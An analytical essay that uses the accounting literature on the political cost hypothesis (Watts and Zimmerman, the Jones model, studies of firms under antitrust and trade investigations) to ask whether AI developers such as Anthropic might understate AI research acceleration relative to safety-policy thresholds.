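# The political cost hypothesis and the understating of AI research acceleration

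## What is AI research acceleration, and why might a developer report it low?

AI developers now use their own AI systems to build the next ones. *AI research acceleration* is how many times faster AI capabilities advance because of that help, compared with a stated earlier rate. At an acceleration of 2, a developer makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. Most of the estimates come from the developers themselves, and the *political cost hypothesis*, from accounting research, gives a reason to examine them carefully. It predicts that firms expecting trouble from government will choose reporting methods that make them look less profitable or less powerful.

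Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks called the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Under it, the company takes on new duties if the pace of progress doubles, such as far stronger security and logs of all critical development work. Every three to six months, Anthropic must also publish a *risk report* in which it judges whether it has reached the doubling. In August 2026 it wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". It also said it was less confident of this than before, the trade publication SiliconANGLE reported. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version of the report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure might be higher. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the private version. Its *Review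 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

Either a developer whose only motive was accuracy or one that feared the duties could have published Anthropic's August sentence.

### What AI systems do in AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) splits AI research into four stages: coming up with ideas and choosing among them, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. AI systems help at every stage, but more at some than at others.

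Designing an experiment largely means writing code and assembling data, and AI helped with these tasks first. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) describes a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. One machine learning researcher there said that on well-chosen tasks AI models did in 30 minutes what would otherwise have taken hours. An employee of a leading AI company was using internal tools to generate about a thousand environments in which future models could learn by trial and error, far more than one person could have built without the tools.

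Running experiments also involves debugging, because large training runs fail in obscure ways. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag that caused the crashes, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. This work would normally take two or three days. For analysis, developers use language models to filter training data and grade solutions at a scale that human graders could not match.

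People still matter most in coming up with ideas. Anthropic reported that Claude could match or beat skilled humans at running a well-specified experiment but was far worse than them at choosing what to work on.

### Share of work, uplift and acceleration

People use three different numbers to describe all this, and often swap one for another.

The *share of work* is the fraction of code or research tasks that AI produces. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper from the AI governance research institute GovAI, cites a figure from August, when AI systems were completing 26% of the company's internal AI research work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. So the share at one company, within a few months, was 80% or 26% depending on what was counted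 and how closely people supervised the work. Neither figure measures how much faster research is going, because AI can write most of the code while researchers wait just as long for a training run to finish. Some of what AI writes is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, a clean-up that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

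*Uplift* is how many times more work a researcher gets done with AI help than without it. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated their uplift at about 4. The company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. It also reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. If an engineer spends half the day coding and half on other necessary work, making coding instant can at most double their output, because the other work still takes just as long. Kwa, a researcher at METR, makes a similar argument about Anthropic's eightfold figure, saying that faster coding can raise output only up to a ceiling if everything else is a strict bottleneck. Others at METR disagree with the modelling. When code output does rise eightfold, much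 of the extra code probably matters less than the code that came before.

Acceleration refers to how fast a whole organisation improves its models. In Brinsa's account of METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, most of the team judged that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a rate of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. To interpret such a figure, readers need to know the cause of the speedup as well as the baseline, since a company can also speed up by hiring or buying more computing power. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, while METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October.

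That same month, Anthropic's staff voted with emoji reactions in informal polls and put their own uplift at about 12 on average. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains how people could work 12 times faster in a company that advances only twice as fast.

Capability gains come from more computing power for training and from better algorithms that get more out of each unit of it, and the two multiply. In a worked example in Anthropic's policy, each grows threefold in a year, for a ninefold combined gain. Two years of such progress yield an 81-fold gain. To reach that in one year while computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3). Doubling the overall pace therefore means roughly tripling the pace of algorithmic progress, the part that researchers control.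 Cotra puts that multiplier at 2.5 to 3.

Tripling the pace of algorithmic progress in turn takes more than three times the labour, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental computing matter equally, which makes the pace of discovery proportional to the square root of labour when computing stays fixed:

pace of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power)

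Three times the pace then takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and its cause, Cotra gives a range of 4 to 9. She raises the answer to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. The equal weighting matters a lot. With a weight of 0.7 on labour instead of 0.5, the ninefold increase shrinks to less than fivefold. Cotra calls the result very uncertain. Its closeness to the staff's 12 is weak support, since METR treated the emoji polls as very loose evidence.

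Because uplift and acceleration are different quantities, a developer can truthfully advertise an uplift of 12 to recruits and report an acceleration below 2 to a regulator. Anyone who confuses the two will suspect a lie where there may be none. Anthropic notes in a footnote to its policy that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

### Thresholds and political costs

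A *capability threshold* is a level of AI ability, or of research acceleration, at which a policy or law requires new safeguards, reports or delays. The developer normally decides whether it has reached the threshold. At Anthropic, in-house experts draft the risk report, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination. The doubling is measured against the fastest sustained pace that Anthropic saw before AI contributed much to the research. It counts only if automation plausibly explains a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to bring still more acceleration. Applying this test requires judgment, so two careful people could reach different conclusions from the same data.

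The decision also affects whether outsiders check it. If Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold and has heavily redacted its public report, it must commission an outside review. Concluding that it has not yet crossed the threshold postpones that obligation, although Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of its governance bodies, can ask for a review at any time, and the company gave METR access in 2026 without having concluded that it had crossed the threshold. At other developers, outsiders have had little evidence with which to check the company's claims. Toner and colleagues describe public evidence on the automation of AI research as almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases from the companies.

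*Political costs* are the losses a firm expects from government or public action against it, such as regulation, taxes, investigations or forced delays. Suppose a manufacturer is under investigation for overcharging, and its managers know that a high profit will look like proof. The firm has just bought a plant for $100 million, and the managers must estimate how long it will last. Choosing five years instead of ten raises the annual charge against profit from $10 million to $20 million. Reported profit is then $10 million a year lower for the first five years, although the firm has spent no more money. Both estimates may be defensible. Reported profit is higher in the later years, when the plant has been fully charged and the investigation is over. The accounting scholars Ross Watts and Jerold Zimmerman included the incentive to make such choices in *positive accounting theory*, which explains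 which methods managers choose without judging which they should choose.

Similarly, a developer that reports an acceleration of 1.8 when it could have reported 2.1 continues its research as before, but the duties that the higher figure would trigger start later.

### Understatement, withholding, caution and error

*Understatement* means reporting a figure below what the developer believes, such as publishing an acceleration of 1.8 when its own best estimate is 2.1. A developer that sincerely thinks its acceleration is 1.5 and reports 1.5 is not understating it, even if the real figure is 2.5. This makes understatement hard to prove, because outsiders rarely know what the developer believes.

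*Withholding* means giving no figure, or keeping back the evidence for one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other AI developers speed up. That is an ordinary commercial motive, and Anthropic's policy lists the protection of intellectual property among the grounds for redaction. Readers at least know that something is missing when redactions are disclosed, but they don't know when a figure is understated.

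Caution can push a reported figure either way. A scientist who is careful about claiming effects will report a speed-up only once the evidence is strong, so the published number comes out low. The number comes out high if a safety officer, being careful about dangers, assumes that the company has crossed the line until someone shows otherwise. Readers therefore can't tell which way a "conservative" estimate leans unless they know what the developer was being conservative about. It helps a lot if the developer publishes the original figure along with any discount. Anthropic published its staff's median uplift of 4 and said it expected the true figure to be lower, so readers can decide whether to accept the discount.

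Some low figures are mistakes. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the company had counted one missing survey response as negative. Such mistakes happen in any survey, and a single one is not evidence of a motive, though a long run of mistakes that all favored the developer could be.

Developers also have strong reasons to publish a figure that is too high. Investors pay for the prospect of rapid progress, and talented engineers like to work where research moves fastest. A high figure also helps developers sell AI coding tools. OpenAI has publicly set a goal of building a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, so it has reason to appear on schedule. Suspicion of hype was common enough that Toner and colleagues added that private conversations had confirmed the heavy use of AI inside the companies. A developer that favours regulation may also want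 a high figure. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down and, by Brinsa's account, gave AI's growing role in building AI as the foremost concern.

One company can face these pressures within a few months. Anthropic told the public in August that it had not reached a doubling. In early November, Cotra reports, it told prospective investors in its share-offering documents that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Possible reasons for the change include faster research between the two dates, the different readers, and securities law, which punishes companies for leaving out known risks. Whether a developer's figures are biased, and in which direction, is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between its documents.

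## What does the political cost hypothesis claim, and how has it been criticised?

The political cost hypothesis grew out of the question of why companies choose particular accounting methods. Until the 1960s, most accounting theorists asked which methods companies ought to use, such as whether to value a factory at its original cost or its current price. Then researchers brought in models from financial economics, which assumed that information and contracts cost nothing. In those models, an accounting method that doesn't affect a company's taxes can't affect its value, so managers have no reason to care which one they use. Yet whole industries had switched from accelerated depreciation, which charges most of an asset's cost in its early years, to charging an equal amount each year, while keeping the old method for tax. Watts and Zimmerman (1990), in *Positive Accounting Theory: A Ten Year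 Perspective*, gave this switch as an example of what the older approach could not explain.

Watts and Zimmerman had started on their own explanation twelve years earlier, in *Towards a Positive Theory of the Determination of Accounting Standards* (1978). They asked what managers stand to gain or lose from an accounting rule, and listed taxes, regulation, managers' pay, bookkeeping costs and political costs.

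### The argument, premise by premise

Suppose a voter suspects that an oil company is overcharging. To act on the suspicion, the voter would have to work out whether the company's profit came from market power or from something harmless, such as a lucky investment, and then persuade enough other people to press for a law. This might take weeks and might save the voter a few dollars a year on fuel. Most people sensibly don't bother, which economists call rational ignorance. Politicians face a milder version of the same problem, since they have far too little time to study all the companies they have to worry about.

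The second premise is that reported profit is easy for these people to use as evidence of monopoly. It is a single number that the company publishes and any newspaper can print. It is poor evidence, but finding better evidence takes much more work.

The hypothesis also claims that high profits bring a company political trouble. Watts and Zimmerman borrowed this idea from the economists George Stigler and Sam Peltzman, who treated regulation as a way of moving wealth from one group to another. A politician who wants to tax an industry needs a reason that voters will understand, and a record profit is one. If so, a company that reports more profit can expect to lose more to government.

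Managers know this, so when the rules give them a choice, they will prefer methods that move profit into later years. The manufacturer under investigation could do this by assuming a shorter life for its plant.

Finally, large companies are the most exposed because more people notice them. Accounting researchers therefore tested the prediction that large firms are more likely than small ones to choose methods that reduce reported profit, and often call it the *size hypothesis*.

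The first two premises are hard to dispute. The argument depends mostly on the third, which assumes that officials act on the reported figure when they could, with some effort, find out more.

### The test on price-level accounting

During the inflation of the mid-1970s, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, the private body that sets US accounting standards, asked for comments on whether companies should adjust their accounts for changes in the general price level. The adjustment would have lowered some companies' reported profits and raised others'. Suppose a company bought a $100 million plant to last ten years, and prices have since risen by half. The ordinary depreciation charge is $10 million a year, but in today's dollars it is $15 million, so adjusted profit is $5 million lower. Now suppose another company owes $100 million in fixed dollars. With inflation at 10%, the real burden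 of that debt falls by roughly $10 million in a year, which the adjusted accounts would show as a gain.

Watts and Zimmerman predicted that large firms would support the new rule if it would lower their earnings, and that all other firms would oppose it if the extra bookkeeping would cost them enough to make lobbying worthwhile. The letters that companies sent to the Board fitted this prediction.

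The prediction was bold because most people would expect a company to oppose a rule that makes it look less profitable. But the test falls short of showing that managers bias their figures. The companies that wrote in chose to do so, and supporting a rule in a letter is different from choosing a method for one's own accounts. A large manufacturer with old plants could also have sincerely believed that ordinary accounts overstated its profit during inflation, and it would have sent the same letter. Watts and Zimmerman's model also combined political costs with taxes, pay and bookkeeping, so its success doesn't show how much political costs mattered.

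### Bonuses and debts pull the other way

Positive accounting theory contains two other well-known hypotheses, and both usually predict that managers will make profit look *higher*.

The *bonus hypothesis* concerns managers whose pay depends on reported profit. They gain from accounting methods that report profit earlier, unless the directors who set their pay adjust for the method. But if profit is going to fall short of the minimum for any bonus, managers do better to lower it further by taking costs now, so that next year's profit looks better. In a 1985 study that Watts and Zimmerman thought a better test than the earlier ones, Paul Healy used the details of bonus plans to work out when managers would want lower profit. He found that their accounting choices raised or lowered profit in line with those incentives.

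The *debt hypothesis* concerns loan agreements, which often include conditions based on the borrower's accounts, such as a limit on dividends. A borrower that breaks a condition may have to renegotiate the loan at considerable cost. The closer a firm is to breaking one, the more its managers gain from accounting methods that raise reported profit. Early studies usually estimated closeness roughly, from the ratio of debt to equity, and most found what the hypothesis predicted.

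A large company with heavy debts and a generous bonus plan therefore has reasons to report higher profits and reasons to report lower ones. Its choice depends on how costly the consequences of each would be, and Watts and Zimmerman said in 1990 that a proper theory requires knowing those relative costs. This is a weakness because, if nobody specifies the costs in advance, a low profit supports the political cost hypothesis, a high profit supports one of the others, and no result counts against the theory as a whole.

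The balance between these incentives also changes over time. Kabir's *Positive Accounting Theory and Science* cites work by Begley and Freedman showing that limits on dividends and borrowing based on accounting figures became much rarer in US public debt contracts between the late 1970s and 1999–2000. A researcher who assumed that the debt incentive was as strong in 2000 as in 1975 would misinterpret the figures. The cleanest way to avoid this problem is to find a moment when political exposure rises sharply and the other incentives stay roughly the same, which is why later researchers turned to firms under investigation.

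### Is a large firm a politically exposed firm?

The early tests used firm size as a proxy for political exposure, on the assumption that the two went together. Ball and Foster (1982), in *Corporate Financial Reporting*, a review of research methods in the field, objected that size can also be a proxy for many other things, including a firm's industry. Large firms are more common in some industries than in others. If the firms in one such industry favour a profit-reducing accounting method for reasons specific to that industry, researchers who test only for size will find that large firms favour the method and wrongly attribute this to politics.

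Considerable evidence supports this objection. By Watts and Zimmerman's own account, a 1981 study by Zmijewski and Hagerman found the size effect only among the very largest firms, and Zimmerman found in 1983 that the effect was due to the oil and gas industry.

Watts and Zimmerman had two replies. Study after study had found that the largest firms tend to use methods that lower their income, and nobody had offered another theory of why. I don't think the first reply helps much, 

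because an industry effect present in every sample of American companies would also produce the same result every time. The second has some force, though the lack of a rival theory is a reason to keep looking for one as much as a reason to accept the theory at hand.

The concentration in oil also has two possible explanations. Size may have been a proxy for the habits of one industry. Or political costs may matter only to firms under intense public attention. In that case they should show up in oil, because oil companies were among the most unpopular businesses in the United States in the 1970s, when fuel was scarce and expensive. Researchers can't use data on size to tell which explanation is right.

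A better approach is to measure exposure to political costs more directly, as Ben Rejeb Attia, Lassoued and Attia (2016) did for Tunisian firms in *Political costs and earnings management*, using executives' political connections and state control of the company. Firms without connections and firms under state control tended to use accounting choices to lower their earnings, especially under the country's former government, when they faced high political costs. Private firms with connections paid less in tax and donations than other firms did. A large company with political connections may therefore be less exposed than a smaller one without them. This support is somewhat indirect, though, since connections had no direct relation to earnings management and mattered only in combination with state control.

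### Weak results and other explanations

Even where the studies found the predicted pattern, it usually explained little. Zmijewski and Hagerman used the incentives each firm's managers faced to predict which combination of accounting methods the firm would use. Their model did not do significantly better than guessing that every firm used the most common combination.

Watts and Zimmerman answered that the guess explains nothing, because it leaves open why that combination is the most common. They also cited Andrew Christie, who had pooled statistics from many studies and concluded that the theory as a whole almost certainly had some explanatory power. Both points are fair, but neither removes the difficulty. A theory that almost certainly explains something may still explain very little, and a faint tendency across hundreds of companies is little help in judging whether one company shaded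 one figure.

In *Empirical research on accounting choice* (2001), Fields, Lys and Vincent reviewed the research of the 1990s and concluded that it had made limited progress. They blamed weak research design and a habit of repeating earlier studies instead of extending them. Watts and Zimmerman had already conceded much of this in a 1990 article, where they called for better measurement and a tighter link between the theory and its tests. They also asked researchers to stop treating a firm's debts and pay plans as fixed causes of its accounting, because managers and investors may settle all of them together.

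That last request allows for an innocent explanation. Lenders, owners and managers have a shared interest in accounting methods that suit the business, and they agree, formally or by custom, on a range of methods that managers may use, which Watts and Zimmerman called the *accepted set*. Two firms may report differently because their accepted sets differ, even if no manager is pursuing a private advantage. Watts and Zimmerman gave the example of Australian property developers, which Ian Zimmer had studied. Accepted practice let these firms add interest to the recorded cost of a building only under contracts where the client reimbursed interest as a cost. Firms without such contracts had to charge the interest against profit at once. An outsider who saw only their lower profits could easily have wrongly suspected a self-serving motive. By Watts and Zimmerman's own account, most studies that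 assumed self-serving choices had not controlled for such differences.

Managers' accounting choices are also hard to measure. Many researchers look at *accruals*, the gap between a firm's reported profit and the cash its operations brought in. They estimate the normal accruals for a firm in its circumstances and call the remainder *discretionary accruals*, the part they attribute to managers' judgement. Kabir objects to treating that remainder as opportunism. Accounting standards require managers to make estimates, so some of the remainder is honest judgement, and some is error in the researchers' model.

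### The quarrel over scientific method

Watts and Zimmerman promoted their approach partly by claiming that they used the word "theory" as natural scientists do. They made this claim most fully in their 1986 book, *Positive Accounting Theory*. Christenson in 1983 and Sterling in 1990 judged positive accounting research by that standard. The researchers mostly collected results that agreed with their theories, and both critics complained that they ignored the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists should try to refute their theories.

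In their 1990 review, Watts and Zimmerman replied that no theory fits every observation, and that researchers should give one up only when another explains more. To a related charge of laxity in their 1978 paper, they answered that no paper would be published if it had to satisfy every rule of method at once. Kabir largely takes their side on Popper, pointing out that scientists would have lost some of their best theories if they had dropped them at the first contrary result. But he argues that comparing explanatory power doesn't tell researchers when to give a new theory a chance, because a new theory rarely explains more than an old one with decades of work behind it. The comparison also doesn't help when each theory explains some things that the other can't.

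Popper's demand that theories be falsifiable still applies here to some extent, because the three hypotheses together can easily explain any result. The remedy is fairly simple. Before looking at the data, researchers should state which incentive they expect to be strongest and what finding would count against that prediction.

Sterling also complained that a discipline devoted to describing what accountants do gives up on asking whether they do it well. He judged the programme's potential accomplishments to be nil. Chambers went further in 1993 and called its advocates a cult. These are objections to what accounting researchers spend their time on. They don't bear on whether the hypothesis is true, because whether managers lower their reported profits under political pressure is a question of fact that doesn't depend on what managers ought to do.

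Kabir raises the more troublesome problem that explaining a choice as a response to political costs is a claim about the manager's reasons, while researchers see only the resulting accounts. Managers in the same position may make different choices, or make the same choice for different reasons. Large samples can show that a pattern exists, but they can't establish why any particular manager followed it.

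### The extension to social disclosure

Some researchers applied the hypothesis to companies' social and environmental disclosures, reasoning that a firm under political pressure would disclose more to improve its standing. In 1991, for example, Ness and Mirza found that environmental disclosure in the annual reports of large British companies was associated with being in the oil industry, and they took this as support for the hypothesis.

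Kabir reports that Milne, in 2002, judged the attempt to explain social disclosure with the political cost hypothesis a failure. One difficulty is that, while reporting lower profits is supposed to reduce political pressure, it is unclear whether publishing a page about oil spills would do the same, because it might reassure readers or alert them to a problem. A researcher can therefore use the hypothesis to explain both a company that discloses a lot, as calming its critics, and one that discloses little, as avoiding attention.

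Other theories fit the same facts. *Legitimacy theory* holds that organisations try to appear to act within society's norms, and *stakeholder theory* that they respond to the groups whose support they need. Under either theory, we would expect oil companies to write about the environment. The original hypothesis is less open to this objection because it concerns a number that is clearly more favourable in one direction, as is an acceleration figure measured against a threshold.

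### Why would a regulator be misled?

A regulator can read the notes to the accounts, where companies describe their methods, and can often demand the records behind them. An accountant can undo the effect of a change in depreciation in an afternoon. If officials can do that, managers gain nothing by choosing the method that gives a lower reported profit, so they lack the motive that the hypothesis assumes.

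The objection is stronger because positive accounting theory developed alongside the view that stock markets are hard to fool. As Kabir explains, researchers in that tradition argued that companies can't systematically mislead investors with accounting changes that don't affect cash flows. It seems odd to claim that investors see through these changes but governments don't.

Investors have a stronger personal incentive than voters to examine a company's accounts. An investor who discovers that profit is overstated can sell the shares before others notice and keep the gain. A voter who discovers that profit is understated gets the same few dollars from a new law as neighbours who never read the accounts. This explains why voters stay ignorant and, to a lesser extent, why busy legislators do, but it doesn't explain why a professional regulator would, since examining accounts is part of a regulator's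 job.

Watts and Zimmerman answer that people in the political process tolerate some opportunism because stopping all of it would cost more than it is worth. They may well expect managers to understate profits, but expecting it doesn't stop it. Suppose that officials open an inquiry into any firm whose true profit they believe is above $100 million, and that they add $10 million to every reported figure because they know firms usually report $10 million too little. A firm that earned $95 million and reported it honestly would appear to have earned $105 million, and would face an inquiry it doesn't deserve. So it reports $85 million, and the officials add $10 million and reach the correct figure. Every firm therefore keeps understating its profit, even though nobody is misled.

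The reported figure can also matter when officials don't believe it. An agency must choose whom to investigate before it has studied any firm closely, and a modest reported profit may keep a firm off the list. A legislator who would rather leave an industry alone can cite a low figure without believing it. Some rules also attach consequences to the reported number itself. Lenders know that borrowers choose their accounting methods, but whether a borrower has broken a loan condition still depends on the figure calculated under the agreed rules. A safety policy works similarly if it imposes duties once the developer itself finds that it has crossed a threshold.

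The objection holds when an expert agency is already examining a particular firm, has its records, and can recalculate the figure and act on the result. The manager then has little to gain from a method the agency will reverse, and may lose the agency's trust. But even then, the hypothesis requires only that managers *expect* a lower figure to help. A finding that firms under pressure report lower figures would be evidence of what managers believe, but it would not show whether any regulator was misled.

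## Do firms lower their reported profits when regulators investigate?

If managers believe that low profits will help them with the government, they should report lower profits in years when the government is paying attention. Accounting researchers have tested this since *Earnings Management During Import Relief Investigations* (Jones, 1991) by studying periods when a firm had something specific to gain from looking poor, such as a tariff on its foreign rivals or the defeat of a bill in Congress. Most of them found lower reported profits than the firms' circumstances seemed to explain. However, the effects are often small, and the usual method of detecting them has known faults.

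### How accruals move profit from one year to another

Accruals are the gap between a company's profit and its cash. They arise partly because accountants record a sale when the company delivers the goods, even if the customer pays months later. Many accruals rest on managers' estimates.

Suppose a firm spends $80 million in cash to make a batch of goods, sells the batch for $100 million and does nothing else. By the end of the year its customers have paid $70 million and still owe $30 million. Some of them won't pay, so the managers must estimate the loss and charge it against this year's profit. The true loss turns out to be $2 million. The table shows, in millions of dollars, what the firm reports if the managers estimate the loss correctly and what it reports if they allow for $6 million instead.

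| Allowance for unpaid bills | Year 1 cash | Year 1 profit | Year 1 accruals | Year 2 cash | Year 2 profit | Year 2 accruals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −10 | 18 | +28 | 28 | 0 | −28 |
| 6 | −10 | 14 | +24 | 28 | 4 | −24 |

The larger allowance lowers the first year's profit by $4 million and raises the second year's by the same amount, because customers then pay bills that the firm had already written off. The cash is the same with either allowance. In each row the two years' accruals cancel out, because a business's total profit over its whole life must equal the cash it ends up with. An accrual that lowers profit now therefore tends to raise it later, which accountants call *reversal*.

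Reversal makes it hard to understate profit for long. To report $4 million too little again in the second year, a firm would have to lower its profit by $8 million, because the first $4 million comes back. Reversal should also produce unusually high profits after an investigation ends, which researchers can look for. How soon these appear depends on the accrual. Unpaid bills are settled within months, but the effect of depreciating a factory too quickly may take ten years to reverse.

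Unlike understated profits, an understated estimate of AI research acceleration doesn't have to be offset later. A developer that reports 1.8 this year when it believes the figure is 2.1 never has to overstate the figure in a later year.

### The Jones model

An investigated firm may have negative accruals for perfectly ordinary reasons. Researchers therefore need an estimate of what its accruals would have been without the investigation, and most of them start from the equation that Jones used:

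TAₜ / Aₜ₋₁ = α(1 / Aₜ₋₁) + β₁(ΔREVₜ / Aₜ₋₁) + β₂(PPEₜ / Aₜ₋₁) + εₜ

TAₜ is the firm's total accruals in year t, and Aₜ₋₁ is its total assets at the end of the year before. Dividing by assets puts large and small firms on the same scale. ΔREVₜ is the change in revenue from the previous year. Growing firms have more unpaid customer bills, which count toward profit before the cash arrives, so β₁ is usually positive. PPEₜ is the recorded value of property, plant and equipment. Firms with more of it charge more depreciation, which lowers profit without using cash, so β₂ is usually negative. εₜ is the part of accruals that the other terms don't explain.

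The researcher estimates α, β₁ and β₂ from years before the investigation, uses them to predict accruals in the investigation year, and subtracts the predicted accruals from the actual ones to get discretionary accruals. Suppose a firm has $1 billion of assets, $600 million of plant and revenue that has grown by $50 million. If β₁ is 0.1, β₂ is −0.08 and α is negligible, its predicted accruals are 0.1 × 50 − 0.08 × 600, or −$43 million. If the firm reports accruals of −$60 million, its discretionary accruals are −$17 million, or −1.7% of assets.

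As Kabir objected, this remainder isn't all deliberate. The cost of a strike would show up in it too.

### Firms asking for protection from imports

American industries that say imports have injured them can ask for tariffs or quotas, and the International Trade Commission considers their profits when judging the injury. Jones predicted that firms applying for this relief would use accruals to lower their reported profits. Their discretionary accruals were significantly negative in the year of the application, which was usually also the year of the Commission's decision. Jones left out two firms that opposed government interference, so the remaining firms had much the same motive.

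However, firms ask for protection when they are doing badly, which could also explain their low reported profits. Galligan (1995), in *The Theory of Political Costs and the Cable Television Industry*, points out that the revenue, cash flow and earnings of Jones's firms all fell in the application year. DeAngelo, DeAngelo and Skinner (1994) found that firms in financial trouble have large and persistent negative accruals anyway. A steelmaker with falling sales writes down unsold stock and closes mills, and both lower its profit without any cash leaving the company. Jones also found no reversal of the accruals in the following year. Real distress would explain that, but so would accruals that take many years to reverse.

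*Earnings management during antidumping investigations* (Magnan and colleagues, 1999) studied firms in Canada that had accused foreign competitors of dumping, or selling at unfairly low prices. It estimated that these firms cut their reported earnings by 6.3% of the previous year's assets. For a firm with $1 billion of assets, that is $63 million, which is enough to turn a good year's profit into a loss.

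Researchers can partly separate understated profits from real financial distress by checking whether firms lower their earnings more when they have more to gain. Godsell, Welker and Zhang, in *Earnings Management During Antidumping Investigations in Europe*, found that European firms lowered their earnings more when their accounts helped set the tariff, and less when they were raising money from shareholders or lenders, who prefer high profits. Firms that can raise money may be healthier, so the second comparison isn't conclusive. But *Telling a tale for a tariff*, a Smith School of Business interview about research on trade cases, reports that private firms understated their profits more than public ones. The likely reason is that private firms have no share price to protect.

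### Antitrust investigations

Firms under antitrust investigation have the motive for lowering reported profits that Watts and Zimmerman originally had in mind. *The Effect of Antitrust Investigations on Discretionary Accruals* (Cahan, 1992) tested 48 investigated firms from 1969 to 1983. Cahan added a variable to the accruals equation, equal to 1 in investigation years and 0 in others, so that each firm served as its own comparison. Accruals were significantly lower in the investigation years. A control group of uninvestigated firms showed no change over the same periods.

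The control group is an improvement, but Galligan finds several weaknesses in the design. The investigations lasted nearly five years on average, and one lasted thirteen, so the pressure on a firm is unlikely to have been constant. The control firms were also smaller than the investigated ones, because the largest firms in an industry were often under investigation together, as eight oil refiners were from 1973 to 1981. Cahan's sample included three car makers under investigation from 1976 to 1981, while Jones's included four that sought import relief in a case completed in 1980. Some of the same low profits may therefore have served as evidence for two different political motives, when the industry was losing money.

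Later studies of competition cases reached the same conclusion. Makar and Alam (1998), in *Earnings Management and Antitrust Investigations*, found accruals that lowered reported profits at firms whose mergers the US authorities were investigating. Königsgruber and Windisch (2014), in *Does European Union policy making explain accounting choices?*, found the same at firms under investigation by the European Commission. Their study matters because most of the earlier evidence was American.

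### The threat of a new law

Galligan's study examines American cable television companies when they were under political attack. Congress had freed almost all cable systems from price regulation in 1984. Prices rose, subscribers complained, and Congress held most of its hearings on the industry in 1989. Supporters of new regulation accused the companies of making monopoly profits, while the companies' defenders pointed to losses in the accounts. The companies' revenue rose every year, so low accruals are hard to attribute to a collapsing business.

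The sample had 24 listed firms in 1989 and 23 in 1990. Galligan estimated normal accruals from the four years before 1989, using each firm's plant, intangible assets and number of subscribers. The table gives the average discretionary accruals as a percentage of total assets.

| Group | 1989 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| All firms | −0.9 | −1.0 |
| Firms with only cable operations | −2.4 | −2.9 |
| Firms with other businesses too | +0.3 | +0.5 |
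| Firms charging above-median prices | −1.7 | −1.8 |
| Firms charging below-median prices | −0.1 | −0.3 |

The average for all firms is just short of the usual standard of statistical significance in both years, and in 1989 ten of the 24 firms had positive discretionary accruals. When Galligan included deferred taxes in the measure of accruals, the average shrank to between −0.5% and −0.7% and could easily have been due to chance.

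The contrast between the groups is better evidence. Companies that sold only cable television had far more to lose from the bill than those that also owned newspapers. After Galligan controlled for the share of revenue from cable, the cable-only firms still had accruals of −1.9% and −2.6%, compared with almost zero for the others. The control was needed because cable systems are expensive to build and carry heavy depreciation, which would make cable-only firms appear to be manipulating their profits even with no bill pending. Firms that expected to have to cut their high prices also had lower accruals, but that difference was less consistent across tests.

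Two of the cable results fit the theory less well. Larger firms had, if anything, *less* negative discretionary accruals, the opposite of what the size hypothesis predicts. There was also no rebound in 1991, though Congress was still working on the law then, so the firms still had a motive to report lower profits. The study later appeared in a journal as Key (1997), *Political cost incentives for earnings management in the cable television industry*.

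The chemical industry faced a similar threat when Congress debated the 1980 Superfund law, which made companies pay for cleaning up hazardous waste. According to *Financial reporting and corporate political connections* (Bleibtreu, Königsgruber and Lanzi, 2022), Cahan, Chavis and Elmendorf found in 1997 that the chemical firms with the most to lose made accounting choices that lowered their reported income at the height of the debate. In a 2005 study of the law's enforcement, Johnston and Rock argued that the Environmental Protection Agency tended to sue whichever polluter had the most money. They found that firms lowered their reported income in the years when the agency named them as potentially responsible for a site. These firms may also have reported lower profits because they honestly expected a large clean-up bill and had to charge it at once.

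Patten and Trompeter studied American chemical firms after a disastrous gas leak in India. Firms that had previously published more about their environmental record lowered their reported earnings less. They suggest that these firms were less exposed to attacks on their reputation, so they had less need to look less profitable.

### Oil prices and elections

Oil companies are a useful test because high oil prices raise their profits and make them less popular. Petrol prices rose sharply when Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. Han and Wang (1998), in *Political costs and earnings management of oil companies*, found that oil firms that stood to earn higher profits used accruals to lower their reported quarterly profits. These firms were doing well, so financial distress can't explain the result.

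Han and Wang also found that oil firms delayed announcing good results during the crisis, although firms usually release good news early. This finding is stronger evidence than its size suggests, because anyone can look up an announcement date, and no estimate of normal accruals is needed.

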